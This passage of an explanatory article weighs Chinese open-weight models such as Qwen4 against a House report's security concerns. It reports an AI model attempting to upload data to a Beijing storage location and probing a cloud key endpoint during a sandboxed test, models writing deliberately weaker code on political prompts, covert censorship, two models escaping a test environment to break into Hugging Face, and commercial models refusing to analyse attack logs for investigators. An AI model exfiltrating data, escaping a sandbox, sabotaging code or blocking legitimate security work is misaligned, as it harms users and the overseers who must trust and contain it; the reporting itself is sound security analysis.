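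The two approaches could produce different decisions. Qwen4-35B-A3B would almost certainly be L1 for cyberattacks, because Zhipu's model is stronger. Qwen4-Max might be too, and DeepSeek's rule would then allow Alibaba to publish it if it also passed in the other three areas. Alibaba and DeepSeek both still publish weights and are both prepared to withhold their strongest model, although Faisal describes them as pulling in opposite directions. The main difference is that DeepSeek has publicly explained how it will decide.

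### The House report on Chinese models

In the House report *Beijing's AI Playbook*, Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar compare Chinese open-weight models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The strongest evidence in the report shows how widely American companies use these models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had made non-trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding program Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI, and the public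 learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

The report also says Chinese models accounted for 41% of one year's downloads on the leading site for open models. Downloads are a rougher measure, because one company can download a model many times and never use it in a product.

DoorDash's answers partly weaken the Huawei comparison. The company said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Phone companies, by contrast, had to remove physical equipment. The Composer 2 case, however, supports the chairmen's point that an adapted and renamed model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower.

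The report also cites breaches of South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Stopping American customers such as Airbnb from using Qwen wouldn't prevent such an attack, because the attacker could still download the weights.

The chairmen make 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

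- Build an American open-weight alternative.
- Set a standard for documenting where a model comes from, and require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.
- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The report's evidence supports the documentation measures most strongly, and they would help even a company that keeps using Qwen. A blanket ban in federal work is simpler to enforce, but it would apply equally to a model that sorts public documents on an isolated computer and an agent with access to a power grid.

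None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment. The main public arguments against restrictions predate the report, so they don't address its evidence. *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), published by People's Daily, reports that nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to the government in August to oppose limits on using Chinese open-weight models. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, presents the letter as a sign of confidence in China's models, but the start-ups' stated concern was access to openly available models. The July statement by 32 companies defends open weights in general and American leadership in them. The chairmen could accept much of it, since they object to where the models come from and want American open models too.

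### What running the model locally protects against

The House chairmen's security concerns fall under four headings, and hosting the model on one's own machines helps with only some of them:

| Concern | Does local hosting remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure: prompts or customer records reach the developer | Yes, unless an agent sends data out | Blocking outgoing connections |
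| Hidden behaviour: the weights cause harmful actions in rare situations | No | Restricting the agent's permissions and checking its work |
| Censorship: the model omits or distorts political information | No | Testing relevant topics, further training |
| Dependence: the supplier changes its terms or stops releasing models | Only for the version already downloaded | Keeping the product able to switch models |

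Data exposure is the clearest case. Users of Alibaba's online service send it every prompt. Weights can't send anything by themselves, so a company that runs Qwen4-35B-A3B as a plain chatbot on its own server doesn't share its prompts with Alibaba. The chairmen raised concerns about the exposure of sensitive prompts and metadata in their April letter to Airbnb, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. The later finding that Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American infrastructure addresses much of that concern.

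An agent is riskier because it can run commands. The best evidence on a Qwen model comes from Cohere, a Canadian AI company that tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the August preview, on security work. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. Instead, it looked through a temporary folder and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage location in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked the request. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

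Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000. At that rate, a company that tried 10,000 calls before adopting the model would have at most about a 10% chance of noticing it, and would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance. A service making ten million calls a week could see up to 100 such attempts in that time.

To investigate further, Cohere gave the model the start of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23–36% of them, the model contacted an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. These percentages don't show how often the model would contact that address in normal use, because Cohere had already started the command.

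Cohere couldn't tell whether the upload was deliberate or an artefact of training. An artefact seems more likely, because Alibaba may well have trained its agents on its own cloud, where commands with such addresses would be common, and because the model sent a test string rather than a customer's file. Cohere also sells competing models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. Even an accidental upload can still leak data. Qwen4-35B-A3B shares the preview's architecture and may share some of its training data, but Cohere's results don't show that it behaves the same way.

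Hidden behaviour can also affect a model's answers. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Blocking network access wouldn't prevent this, because the flaw would be in the code that a programmer then uses. Reviewing the code would help catch the flaw, whether or not the cause was deliberate.

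Censorship trained into a model also remains when its weights are downloaded. The chairmen's letter to Airbnb relied on an earlier committee report, which found that DeepSeek's model covertly censored and manipulated information in line with Chinese law. Similar behaviour in Qwen is plausible because Alibaba is subject to the same law, but the report did not test Qwen4. Such censorship would matter a great deal in a history lesson but very little in a summary of a complaint about a broken shower.

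On dependence, the chairmen point out that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Neither would stop someone who already has Qwen4-35B-A3B from using it, because its Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable. But a company that builds its product around Qwen may want the next version and has no right to it.

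The most useful precautions for agents apply to models from any country. Avijit Ghosh, who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and the sandbox it runs in. In Cohere's test, for example, the sandbox stopped the upload even though no one knew why the model had attempted it.

### What users gain from open weights

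The most obvious benefit of downloadable weights is privacy, because a hospital or law firm can analyse confidential records without sending them to Alibaba or an American provider. More organisations can afford to do this with Qwen4-35B-A3B because it runs on a single graphics card, while most stronger open models need far more hardware.

Cost also matters to larger companies. Airbnb reportedly said it relied on Qwen rather than American alternatives to save money and gain speed, according to MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns*. The House chairmen acknowledge in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater room for customisation.

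Open weights let outside researchers examine a model without its developer's permission. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Researchers can also look for problems that the developer missed or didn't publish. Cohere could run its tests of a Qwen model on its own machines, in a sandbox it controlled.

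Hugging Face's experience in July shows how open weights can help with defence. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial American models refused because the logs contained attack code. It used a local copy of Zhipu's GLM 5.2 instead, as Stan (2026) describes in *Hugging Face CEO*. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it benefits from publicising the story, but the commercial models' filters did fail to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Closed providers could reduce this problem by approving security teams in advance, though a team without approval would still be refused in an emergency.

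That example is more relevant to open weights in general than to Qwen4-35B-A3B, because defenders can also download the stronger models that limit its marginal risk. Qwen4-35B-A3B is likely to be most useful to defenders for routine work, such as sorting alerts on a company's own computers, where privacy and low cost matter more than the highest capability.
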